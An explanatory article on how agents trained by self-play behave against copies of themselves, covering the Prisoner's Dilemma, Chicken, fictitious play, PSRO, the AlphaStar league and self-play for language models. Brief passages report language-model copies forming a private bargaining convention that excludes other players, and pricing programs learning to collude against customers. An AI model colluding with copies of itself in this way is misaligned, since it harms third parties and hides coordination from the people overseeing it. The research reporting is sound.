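# Self-play and the choice to win, yield or cooperate: how agents behave against copies of themselves

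## What it means for an agent to play against a copy of itself

Self-play means training or testing an agent against itself, a past version of itself, or another instance of the same model or algorithm. Most work on self-play is in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, repeating actions that earned it reward. *A Generalized Framework for Self-Play Training*, by Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, traces the idea to an early checkers program that played both sides, using the same function to judge positions for each. Later examples include TD-Gammon, which reached expert level at backgammon, and AlphaGo, which combined self-play with records of human moves and beat the world champion at Go.

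In board games like these, an agent playing against its copy can only try to win. In other settings, it can also yield or cooperate. Two copies of a bargaining program can each hold out for the larger share, or one can yield, which means knowingly accepting the lower payoff so that the other gets the higher one. They can also settle on a joint strategy that leaves both better off than if both held out. The outcome depends on the game's payoffs, the learning rule, whether anything distinguishes the copies, and whether they know they are copies.

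### What counts as a copy

Researchers have used the term "self-play" loosely. Hernandez and colleagues complain that it never had a formal definition and that this led to conflicting conceptions. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) distinguishes "algorithm self-play", where all agents run the same learning algorithm, from "policy self-play", where an agent's policy trains directly against itself. To study how copies treat each other, we need to separate four cases.

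In the narrowest sense, an agent plays a copy of itself when the same policy fills both seats. A policy is a rule that turns what an agent observes into probabilities of actions, and a seat is one of the player positions in a game, such as first or second mover. Hernandez and colleagues use the term naive self-play for training in which the newest version of the policy occupies every seat, so each update changes all the seats at once. Albrecht and colleagues point out that learning can be much faster this way because the experience from every seat trains one policy. However, the seats must have symmetrical roles, and the game must look the same from each of them. Identical policies can still produce different moves. If a policy cooperates half the time and each copy draws its own random number, the two will make different moves in about half of their games.

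Agents can also share weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts, and still behave differently because the network receives different inputs for each agent. In *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*, Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020) used one network for all the merchants in a simulated market and gave it each merchant's type, which included their risk aversion. Even an index number for each agent is enough, so two copies with the same weights may follow quite different rules depending on their number. This matters a lot in games where one player has to yield.

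A third kind of copy is a checkpoint, a past version of the policy frozen at some earlier moment in training. Researchers keep checkpoints because an agent that plays only its latest self can end up strong against recent versions and weak against older ones. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) had the agent play each training game against a checkpoint with some fixed probability, and against its current self otherwise. The checkpoint does not learn, so its policy stays fixed while the agent plays against it.

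Finally, copies can share an algorithm or a model but have separate memories. Two learning programs can start from identical code, have different experiences and come to behave differently. Two instances of one language model have the same weights, but each has its own context (the text it has received and written so far), and in a negotiation each may have private information. DiGiovanni and Zell (2021), in *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning*, take this as the central case. They study "compatibility", which is how well copies of an algorithm do when they meet, if many users adopt it.

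### Strategies, payoffs and equilibrium

DiGiovanni and Zell define a strategy as a map from the stage of the game and the player's situation to a probability distribution over actions. "Strategy" is the game theorists' term, and reinforcement-learning researchers use "policy" to mean nearly the same thing. When two players each choose once from a short list of actions, a payoff matrix fully describes the game, with a row for each of the first player's actions, a column for each of the second player's, and both players' rewards in each cell. A game is symmetric if a player's payoff depends only on its own choice and its opponent's, not on whether it is the first or second player.

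Two symmetric payoff matrices cover most interactions between copies outside pure competition. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player scores 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, the scores are 1 and 0. Each player therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better when they both cooperate (3 each) than when they both defect (1 each).

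In Chicken the players are on a collision course, and each can yield or stand firm.

| | Other yields | Other stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4, 4 | 2, 7 |
| Stand firm | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Now the best move depends on what the other player does. A player does better by standing firm against a yielder (7 rather than 4) and by yielding against a player who stands firm (2 rather than 0). Albrecht and colleagues use a version of Chicken with the same 7, 2 and 0 but with 6 each for mutual yielding. With 4 each, two yielders collect 8 between them, less than the 9 that a yielder and a firm player collect.

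A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since a player who switches to cooperation while the other still defects drops from 1 to 0, and a player who switches to defection while the other still cooperates rises from 3 to 5. Chicken has two equilibria in which one player stands firm and the other yields, and a third in which both choose at random. Under this definition, one player's strategy changes while the other's stays fixed, which is a slightly odd test when the other player is a copy.

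In a repeated game, players face the same payoff matrix every round, and a strategy can depend on everything that has happened so far. A famous example is tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. If the players know which round is the last, they may behave differently as it approaches. Theorists often avoid this by letting the game end after each round with a fixed probability. This is equivalent to discounting future rewards, so a discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to a 10% chance of stopping after each round.

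The term "meta-strategy" has two easily confused meanings. It can mean a rule for choosing among strategies. DiGiovanni and Zell describe one such algorithm, AWESOME, which plays the best response to its opponents as long as they seem to follow a fixed strategy, and switches to an equilibrium computed in advance once the evidence suggests they don't. In population training, where an agent practises against a pool of stored policies, the meta-strategy is the set of probabilities used to pick its opponents from the pool. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two examples. Fictitious self-play draws all earlier versions with equal probability, while policy-space response oracles takes its probabilities from a Nash equilibrium of the matrix of results between stored policies.

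### Improving alone and improving together

Suppose a learner has a single adjustable number, its probability of cooperating in one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Write J(x, y) for the expected payoff of a player who cooperates with probability x against an opponent who cooperates with probability y. Weighting the four cells of the matrix by their probabilities gives

J(x, y) = 3xy + 0·x(1 − y) + 5(1 − x)y + 1·(1 − x)(1 − y) = 1 − x + 4y − xy.

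Put the same policy in both seats, so that x and y are both equal to p, and the payoff becomes

J(p, p) = 1 + 3p − p².

The slope of this curve is 3 − 2p, which is always positive, falling from 3 when the copies never cooperate to 1 when they always do. A learner that climbs the curve will therefore raise p until both copies cooperate every time and earn 3 each. This is joint improvement, in which the learner changes the play of both seats at once, as if the copy makes the same change.

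One-sided improvement starts from the same point but differentiates J with respect to x alone, holding the copy's y fixed at p. The slope is −1 − y, which equals −(1 + p) at y = p. It is always negative, between −1 and −2, so the learner lowers its probability of cooperating until it always defects. Its copy does the same, and both earn 1.

The two slopes differ by the effect of the copy's change, which one-sided improvement leaves out. Raising y while x stays at p adds 4 − p to the learner's payoff per unit of change, and −(1 + p) + (4 − p) = 3 − 2p. The table shows each rule applied from p = 0.5, with p moving at each step by a tenth of the slope and stopping at 0 or 1.

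| Step | p, joint | Payoff to each | p, one-sided | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 2.25 | 0.500 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 2.61 | 0.350 | 1.93 |
| 2 | 0.860 | 2.84 | 0.215 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 0.988 | 2.99 | 0.094 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 3.00 | 0.000 | 1.00 |

The first one-sided step lowers the learner's probability of cooperating from 0.5 to 0.35. If the copy still cooperated half the time, this would raise the learner's payoff from 2.25 to about 2.48. But the copy adopts the new policy too, so it also cooperates less, and each player's payoff falls to 1.93.

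Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a player who knows that its opponent is identical should consider only the cases where both use the same strategy (x = y). For a training algorithm, whoever writes the update rule decides this.

### Which of the two ordinary self-play does

The usual training method improves each copy's own reward as if the other copies stayed fixed, even though they share weights and any change to the weights changes them all. Vadori and colleagues worked out what the standard update computes when many agents run on one network and each receives its own reward. On average, it is equivalent to putting every agent on the current policy, picking one at random, and taking a step along the one-sided slope, which improves that agent's own reward while the others stay on the current policy. They also note that this procedure matches an existing formal definition of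 self-play.

They also give a convergence result for games in which, roughly, a quantity resembling skill rises by some minimum amount whenever a player finds a worthwhile deviation from playing against itself. In these games, self-play in steps of at least a given size takes finitely many steps to reach an approximate symmetric Nash equilibrium, one with the same policy in every seat. The one-round Prisoner's Dilemma is one of these games. Every profitable deviation there is a move towards defecting, so the "skill" that self-play builds up is the probability of defection.

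Policy-gradient methods, which include most of these algorithms, make a move more likely in proportion to the reward credited to it. Ordinary self-play credits each seat's move with that seat's own reward. Defection then earns 5 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while cooperation earns 3 and 0, so defection is better in both cases. Crediting each move with the sum of the two rewards reverses this, even though the network and the games stay the same. Cooperation then earns 6 against a cooperator and 5 against a defector, while defection earns 5 and 2. Cooperation's expected advantage over defection is 3 − 2p, the joint slope again.

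*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans et al., 2024) proves the general result that, in a symmetric game, differentiating one player's reward through both players' moves gives an update proportional to that of self-play with shared rewards. The paper adds this update to its own training method because agents trained only against a rational opponent did not learn to cooperate with themselves. It also calls this update self-play, so a method's name doesn't reliably show which gradient it follows. One has to check which player's reward multiplies each player's moves in the update.

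A corollary in the same paper gives a separate reason to think that ordinary self-play is one-sided. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's equal loss, the joint update is zero. Two identical policies in a symmetric game of that kind average a payoff of 0 however well or badly they play, so changing the shared policy cannot raise the average. Programs did get better at backgammon and Go by playing themselves, so the joint update cannot have driven their improvement. A programmer can also cause this problem by accident. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves that GRPO, a popular algorithm for training language models, gets no strategic learning signal from a zero-sum game if the programmer scores a single output in both roles and normalises the two scores together. Using separate copies of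 the policy, or normalising the scores in separate groups, avoids the problem.

Shared weights make the one-sided slope slightly awkward to write down, because the textbook formula differentiates with respect to one player's parameters alone, and players that share a network have no separate parameters. *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks* (2025) avoids this problem by introducing a second, adjustable version of the strategy, substituting it for one player at a time while everyone else keeps the original, and setting the two versions equal only after taking the derivative. The problem doesn't arise when the opponent is a stored past version of the agent, because a frozen checkpoint doesn't change as the agent learns, so the step is automatically one-sided.

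Agents can therefore share weights without sharing rewards. Vadori and colleagues note that the work that introduced parameter sharing compared it with two other training approaches, both of which required agents to share rewards. For language models, Piche and colleagues define one version in which each agent maximises its own return and another, otherwise identical, in which each maximises the sum of the agents' returns. When they trained several open-source models on their own returns in repeated social dilemmas, average rewards fell to the level of greedy play, as expected from the negative slope. Aghajohari and colleagues likewise report that standard reinforcement learners typically end up defecting unconditionally in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

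The result holds typically rather than always because the derivation covers a single round between players without memory. Once a strategy can respond to the previous round, defecting now can reduce a player's later rewards, and a one-sided learner can in principle discover this. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) identifies conditions under which two copies of a simple learning algorithm that both start by always defecting learn a cooperative strategy without pooling their rewards.

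## Why copies keep competing when one side's gain is the other's loss

Copies can learn to cooperate only if both can gain from it. In a two-player zero-sum game they can't, because a copy that yields loses exactly what the other wins. In Chicken, by contrast, yielding to an opponent that won't yield raises a copy's own payoff from 0 to 2, because it avoids a crash that is bad for both.

### What each copy can secure alone

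The basic result about these games is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Let A be the table of the row player's payoffs, and let x and y be the probabilities with which the row and column players choose their moves. The row player's expected payoff is xᵀAy, and according to the theorem

max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy) = v.

The left side is the highest payoff the row player can guarantee itself if the column player knows x and picks the most damaging reply. The right side is the lowest payoff the column player can hold the row player to if the row player knows y. The number v is the value of the game.

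In rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If players had to commit to a single move, the left side would be −1 and the right side 1, because whoever moves second can see the first move and beat it. If they can randomize, both sides equal 0, because a player who picks each move with probability 1/3 expects 0 against any opponent. The value of every symmetric zero-sum game is 0, because whatever payoff one player can guarantee, the other can guarantee with the same strategy, and two payoffs that sum to zero can't both be positive.

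This means that copies cannot both gain from a bargain. Each can guarantee itself a payoff of 0 alone, and any joint plan, including taking turns to lose, gives them a total of 0. If a plan gives one copy more than 0, the other gets less than it could have secured alone.

Since identical policies always average 0 against each other, a copy can gain only if it changes and the other doesn't. If both copies play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, a copy that switches to always playing paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 per game.

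When copies play each other in a zero-sum game, their average score over both seats is 0, even if one seat has an advantage, as the first player does in tic-tac-toe. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the training objective for each seat separately, which makes the update one-sided.

### Why beating the latest copy can lead nowhere

An agent can learn by improving against a fixed copy of itself, but this doesn't always lead to better play. Suppose an agent playing rock-paper-scissors starts with rock and repeatedly switches to the best response to its latest copy, meaning the strategy that earns the most against it. The agent moves to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Each new version beats the previous one in every game, but the fourth is identical to the first, so an engineer who looked only at those results would wrongly think the agent kept improving.

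In 1951 George W. Brown proposed fictitious play, which avoids this. Each player responds to how often the opponent has played each move, instead of only to the latest move. The table shows two copies that both start with rock and keep their last move when two moves are equally good. The last column gives the average payoff of the best response to the moves so far. This payoff is 0 at equilibrium.

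| Rounds played | Run just finished | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Best response earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3 paper | 1, 3, 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 6 scissors | 1, 3, 6 | 0.30 |
| 19 | 9 rock | 10, 3, 6 | 0.21 |
| 31 | 12 paper | 10, 15, 6 | 0.16 |
| 46 | 15 scissors | 10, 15, 21 | 0.13 |
| 64 | 18 rock | 28, 15, 21 | 0.11 |

The players still cycle through the moves in the same order, but repeat each move for longer and longer runs. Only the frequencies converge, because each run becomes a smaller share of the record. Convergence is slow, and the best response's payoff takes about 6,600 rounds to fall to 0.01. The online chapter *Fictitious Play* shows the same slow approach to one third each. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the frequencies converge to optimal strategies in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely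 many moves. As Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, the modern version used in the table differs slightly from Brown's, because its players update their beliefs at the same time rather than in turn.

Robinson's guarantee doesn't hold for all games. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley described a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 2, a loss scores 1 and a tie scores 0, so the players' combined score varies. From some starting points, the frequencies of the players' moves never settle.

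A programmer who trains an agent this way has to keep the old versions and deploy a random mixture of them, because the latest version alone may always play rock.

### Policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play gives every past version the same weight, however weak it was. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, let the programmer choose the weights. Their algorithm, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), treats whole policies as if they were single moves in a larger game. It works as follows:

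1. Start with one stored policy, which moves at random, and record its average result against itself in a payoff table.
2. From the table, compute a meta-strategy, which sets the weight of each stored policy.
3. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the meta-strategy. The opponents are frozen, so this is an ordinary single-agent learning problem, and any reinforcement-learning algorithm will do.
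4. Add the new policy to the store, simulate the games needed to fill in its row and column of the table, and return to step 2.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, we can start from rock rather than random play and use a Nash equilibrium of the table as the meta-strategy. With only rock in the store, the best response is paper. In the table of rock and paper, the equilibrium puts all its weight on paper, so the next response is scissors. Once scissors is added, the equilibrium gives each policy a weight of one third. No new policy can earn more than 0 against that mixture, so the search ends.

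Several older methods are PSRO with particular weights. Putting all the weight on the previous policy gives the endless cycle described above, equal weights give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give double oracle. Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in two-player games with finitely many strategies, but in the worst case it has to add every strategy in the game first, as it did here. Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that it needs a much smaller share of the strategies in many longer games.

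The paper also objects to equilibrium weights. A policy trained only against equilibrium opponents never visits the situations those opponents avoid, and it may play badly if a weaker or more unusual opponent leads it there. The paper's meta-strategies therefore give every stored policy some minimum probability. The size of the table is another problem. It has Kⁿ entries for n players with K policies each, so ten policies per player need 100 entries with two players and 1,000 with three. To save space, the paper adds a version that trains a fixed number of policies in parallel and estimates the weights during training.

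Researchers are still developing the method, for example in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) and in *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), which uses language models to generate the policies.

### The AlphaStar league

The best-known use of a population of copies is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. StarCraft strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, report that agents learned quickly through self-play but could cycle through such strategies indefinitely. Fictitious play wasted many games on old versions the agent already beat almost every time.

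Their remedy was to choose opponents according to how often the agent beats them. If the agent beats an opponent with probability x, that opponent's weight is (1 − x) raised to some power. Suppose the power is 2 and the agent beats three stored opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the hardest opponent gets 71% of the games and the easiest about 1%. Vinyals and colleagues compared this "prioritised" rule with the alternatives in a simplified setting with one map and one match-up. Ratings are on the Elo scale, where a higher-rated agent is expected to win more often. The last column is the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

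| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest self only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest self, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Pure self-play produced an agent that was nearly the strongest but could no longer beat some of its earlier versions. Adding past versions as training opponents fixed this without weakening the agent.

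The full system, called the league, had three kinds of agent. The main agents were meant to become strong. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against all past players in the league, chosen by the prioritised rule. They played the remaining 15% against earlier main agents they could no longer beat and past exploiters, or used those games for more self-play if there were no such opponents.

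Main exploiters were trained to beat the current main agents. When an exploiter was winning less than 20% of the time, it played half its games against older versions of the main agents, so that it had something to learn from. Once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the system stored a frozen copy and reset the exploiter to its starting point, a network trained to imitate human players. League exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. The system stored frozen copies of them too, and each time it did, there was a 25% chance that it reset the exploiter.

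The league ran for 44 days with three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters, and stored almost 900 players. The final AlphaStar placed above 99.8% of ranked human players. In the simplified setting, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Huang, Wu and colleagues at Tencent later gave the exploiters specific goals, and report that this made the exploiters much better at finding weaknesses.

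DeepMind (2019) compared exploiters to friends who help a player train by exposing flaws, and concluded that "playing to win is insufficient". This help comes from the engineers' choice of who plays whom, not from cooperation between copies. In each game, an exploiter still tries to win, and a main agent gains nothing by letting it.

### How copies could gain by not competing

The argument against bargains needs exactly two players whose rewards sum to zero, and training setups often depart from this.

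Programmers often speed up learning by adding shaping rewards, which are small bonuses for useful behaviour along the way. Suppose two copies can each gather resources or attack, and a successful attack wins the game. If both gather until the game ends in a draw, each earns a bonus of 0.3.

| | Other gathers | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | 0.3, 0.3 | −1, 1 |
| Attack | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The bonus turns a zero-sum game into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both copies would now do better if neither attacked, but in a single round each can still improve its own score by attacking, so both attack. If the bonus is larger than 1, a player no longer gains by attacking a gatherer, and a peaceful draw becomes an equilibrium that ordinary self-play can reach. AlphaStar's training reward wasn't strictly zero-sum either, since Vinyals and colleagues added rewards for following build orders from human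 games, which both players could earn in the same match.

Long games can have a similar effect if playing on lowers both sides' payoffs. Say a player has a 10% chance of winning, and finishing the game takes 0.3 from each side's payoff. Playing on is worth 0.1 − 0.9 − 0.3 = −1.1, while resigning is worth −1. Resigning is therefore better for the player, and it also raises the opponent's expected payoff from 0.5 to 1. Discounting future rewards doesn't have this effect on its own, because it shrinks the win and the loss by the same factor. The two sides' payoffs still sum to zero, and the losing side prefers to prolong the game.

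With three or more players, some can gain at the expense of the rest even if all the payoffs sum to zero. In one such game, each of three players names one of the others, and any two who name each other take one point from the third and split it. Every pair has a reason to collude. But three identical copies that all name the player on their left never form a pair. To collude, they need a way to tell the seats apart. Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high similarly gain at their customers' expense.

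### Language models that negotiate with themselves

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) changed the rewards of the game Deal or No Deal from cooperative to competitive without changing its other rules. Two players discuss how to divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has different, private point values for the items. Each then submits a secret proposal listing the items it will take. If the proposals don't add up to the whole collection, both score nothing.

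Each player's reward is X + λY, where X is the value of its own items to it and Y is the value of the other player's items to that player. When λ = 0, each player counts only its own items, and the paper calls the game semi-competitive. The game is fully cooperative when λ = 1 and zero-sum when λ = −1. In each of up to ten rounds of training, two copies of GPT-3.5, at the time the most capable model the public could fine-tune, played 500 games. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the dialogues of players who scored above average.

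| Objective | Self-play score before and after | Score with humans before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-competitive | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Cooperative | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |

Scores rose mostly because the copies reached deals more often. They agreed in 6.8% of games before training, and in 96.4% of semi-competitive games and 91.0% of cooperative ones afterwards. Dividing the semi-competitive scores by the agreement rates gives about 6 points per completed deal both before and after training, so the model had learned to follow the rules rather than bargain harder. Liao and colleagues reach much the same conclusion. In the semi-competitive games against humans, the upward trend in scores disappeared when they excluded games without a deal.

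Zero-sum training didn't improve the model's performance against GPT-4, and in preliminary tests with humans the model failed to reach a deal in roughly 95% of games. Copies of the model did agree with each other more often, but through a private convention in which each submitted the items the other player should receive. For example, if two copies agree that the first gets two books and the second gets one, the first submits one and the second submits two, so the proposals still add up to three. If GPT-4 takes the second player's place and submits its own share of one, the proposals add up to two and both players score nothing.

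Here the copies settle on a joint strategy in a nominally zero-sum game, though neither yields to the other. The training data probably explain this. So few games had a winner that the researchers also kept dialogues from games that ended in a valid deal with a score of zero. Both copies could then pass the filter together, so they shared an interest in agreeing by any means. Liao and colleagues attribute the failure to how few games gave any reward, since some of those few had succeeded through a bad strategy.

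### Zero-sum self-play as training for reasoning

More recent work gets better results from zero-sum games, though its main aim is to improve general reasoning. *SPADE* (2026), in a review of self-play for language models, describes an earlier method that used a word game called Adversarial Taboo. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, a very small form of poker, and a simple negotiation game with a winner and a loser. One model played both seats, with its current seat specified in the prompt.

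Their main technical addition was to track the average result for each seat in each game and subtract it from the reward. If the first player wins 60% of games and loses the rest, its average is 0.2, so a win counts as 0.8 and a loss as −1.2. For the second player, a win counts as 1.2 and a loss as −0.8. This way the model isn't rewarded for the advantage of moving first. Without the correction, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its scores on reasoning tests fell.

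The model's win rate against a version from 16 steps earlier stayed between 50% and 52% throughout training, so Liu and colleagues had to measure progress with outside opponents and tests. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, its average win rate over six games, three of which it hadn't trained on, rose from 18.7% to 59.5%. In the negotiation game it rose from 15.6% to 33.2%. Zero-sum self-play can therefore improve a language model's play against a different model, although the results of Liao and colleagues might suggest otherwise. The two studies used different models, games and learning rules, and it isn't clear which of these explains the different results. One difference is that SPIRAL learned from losses as well as wins, whereas Liao and colleagues discarded the losing dialogues. SPIRAL's gains look smaller next to an instruction-tuned model in the same comparison, which averaged 57.6% and did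 better at negotiation, with 46.2%.

The average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Fine-tuning it on 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the score only to 39.7%. Models that had already received more training gained less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 23.9% to 25.9%, and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 60.4% to 61.8%.

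Li and colleagues had a language model write 26 new games. Fixed code handles the rewards, so every game stays zero-sum whatever rules the model invents, and a second model programs each game independently to check that the two versions agree. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model playing these games against itself, which raised its average on 13 benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5. Playing against its own copy then raised the average to 64.9. Most of the improvement came from imitation. Much of that didn't depend on games, since training on the same amount of non-game reasoning data from the same larger model brought the average to 60.8.

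## When one copy has to give way

In Chicken, unlike in a zero-sum game, the two copies' combined payoff depends on the outcome. The highest total is 9, which they get when one yields and the other stands firm. If two identical policies face identical situations, nothing determines which one should yield.

### What identical copies can earn

Suppose the other player yields with probability q. Yielding then earns 4q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 2q on average, and standing firm earns 7q. These are equal when q = 0.4, so in the only Nash equilibrium where both copies use the same strategy, each yields with probability 0.4. Each earns 2.8 on average, and they crash in 36% of games.

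The copies could do better if they could both adopt any probability p they liked. Each would then earn

4p² + 2p(1 − p) + 7(1 − p)p = 9p − 5p²,

which is highest at p = 0.9, where it equals 4.05. Both copies yield in 81% of games, exactly one yields in 18%, and they crash in 1%. This is barely better than always yielding, which earns 4. If they took turns, each would average (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5.

| Arrangement | Chance of a crash | Average payoff to each |
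|---|---|---|
| Each yields with probability 0.4 | 36% | 2.80 |
| Both always yield | 0% | 4.00 |
| Each yields with probability 0.9 | 1% | 4.05 |
| They take turns | 0% | 4.50 |

The training rule determines the probability p of yielding that a shared policy learns. Ordinary self-play adjusts p as if only one copy's behavior would change. The slope of that copy's payoff is then 2 − 5p, which is positive below 0.4 and negative above it, so p settles at 0.4. If the rule accounts for both copies changing together, the slope is 9 − 10p and p settles at 0.9. That point isn't an equilibrium, because a copy that switched alone to always standing firm would earn 6.3 instead of 4.05.

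When copies have separate weights, any small difference between them grows. If one yields with probability 0.45, the other's slope is 2 − 5 × 0.45 = −0.25, so it yields less often. This makes yielding more attractive to the first, and eventually one always yields and the other never does. They avoid crashes, but one earns 2 and the other 7 every time.

### What can break the tie

The simplest solution is to include the seat in the policy's input. "Yield in the first seat and stand firm in the second" is a single policy that both copies can follow, and it averages 4.5 over the two seats. Developers do something similar with language models. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) says Anthropic's Claude Research coordinated several instances of Claude through prompts that gave them fixed roles, such as searching or handling citations. Epoch AI expected developers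 to replace these hand-written roles by training models to coordinate.

Copies without labels can take turns by using private randomness and memory. Each yields at random until their moves first differ. After that, whoever yielded in the previous round stands firm, and the other yields. If the game has a 10% chance of ending after each round, the best probability of yielding during the random phase is about 0.77, and each copy averages 4.37 per round. No threats are needed to sustain the rotation, because the yielder would get 0 instead of 2 by standing firm, and the other would get 4 instead of 7 by yielding.

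Memory alone isn't enough to make two deterministic copies act differently, because copies with the same history make the same move, which gives them the same history again. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, studied a Bayesian learner that always takes the action with the lowest expected loss. It had this problem when it played its copy in Chicken, but it learned to alternate with its copy in Battle of the Sexes. This is probably because the two players in that game get different payoffs for the same pair of moves, so the copies have different histories.

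Copies can also use a shared random signal to decide which one yields. In 1974 Robert Aumann introduced the correlated equilibrium, in which a device draws a combination of moves at random and each player learns only its own move. This arrangement is an equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying. In Chicken, the device can toss a coin to choose who yields. A player told to yield knows that the other will stand firm, so it obeys, and each averages 4.5 without any memory. Identical copies have to receive different signals, though, because if both see only "heads", they still make the same move.

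With the payoffs used here, the players can average at most 4.5 each, since no outcome is worth more than 9 in total. In the version of Chicken that pays 6 each for mutual yielding, the device can do better if a player can't always tell what the other was told to do. Suppose that half the time it tells both to yield, and otherwise it tells one, picked at random, to stand firm and the other to yield. A player told to yield then knows there is a 2/3 chance that the other was told the same. It can expect about 4.67 whether it yields or stands firm, so it has no reason to disobey, and each player averages 5.25.

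Animals may settle contests by ownership. In John Maynard Smith's hawk-dove model, a hawk fights for a resource and a dove retreats from a hawk. The game is a form of Chicken when injury harms an animal more than the resource benefits it. In a third strategy, which he called "bourgeois", an animal fights if it is the owner and retreats if it is the intruder. If each animal is the owner half the time, bourgeois animals average 4.5 against each other with the Chicken payoffs above. An animal that always stood firm against them would average 3.5, and one that always yielded would average 3, so neither strategy could spread among them.

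Ownership can settle the contest as long as both animals can see who the owner is, even if it doesn't make the owner stronger or the resource more valuable to it. The opposite rule, under which owners always retreat, is just as stable in this model. A player could also try to settle the contest by committing to stand firm, as a Bully does, but if its copy does the same, they crash.

### Whether learning programs discover turn-taking

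Much of the research on learned turn-taking uses a game called Battle of the Exes, in which two people want to avoid each other but both prefer the same café. In one version, if they go to different places, the player at the preferred café earns 3 and the other earns 2. If they meet, both earn nothing. People often learn to take turns at the preferred café, particularly when they can see each other approaching.

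Programs can learn this too, but very slowly. *Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement learners* (2019) used Q-learning, in which each agent keeps updating its estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each situation. When the agents chose simultaneously, they always learned to take turns if they valued future rewards highly enough (a discount factor above 0.995), learned in small enough steps, and played more than 100,000 episodes, whereas human participants needed around 25. Making the agents weigh losses more heavily sped up learning. When agents could change direction on the way, those without loss aversion learned to keep switching and put off the decision forever, like two people blocking each other in a corridor.

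*The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to as many as ten agents. In its Honey-Jar Game, each agent repeatedly chooses to move towards a prize or stay put. An agent that arrives alone earns 100. If several but not all arrive together, each gets a small reward, and if all arrive together, none gets anything. Turn-taking is perfect when each of the n agents wins exactly once in every run of n consecutive episodes.

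Papadopoulos and colleagues measured how close Q-learners came to perfect turn-taking in each run of n episodes. On their main measure, the trained agents scored 34% to 74% below agents that moved at random. They did not rely on the usual measure of fairness, the lowest total reward divided by the highest, because it ignores the order of wins and leaves out any agent that earned nothing. If one agent wins 500 times in a row and another wins the next 500, the ratio is 1, although they never took turns. The Q-learners' ratio often exceeded 0.9.

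On a stricter measure that rewards only outright wins, agents without memory of the last winner scored 20% below random play with two agents and 92% below with ten. Memory reduced the gap to 10% in the largest group, but with five agents it was still 76%. Replacing the tables of estimates with a neural network didn't help in a test with three agents. Agents using the network scored 0.126 on the main measure, compared with 0.134 for ordinary Q-learning and 0.359 for random play.

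Too little training might explain some of the failure. The pairs trained for 1,000 episodes, about a hundredth as many as the earlier agents needed in their simpler game. But groups of ten trained for more than 385,000 episodes and still failed, and pilot runs with other training lengths showed similar trends. All the agents also learned at the same time, so each had to adapt to others that kept changing.

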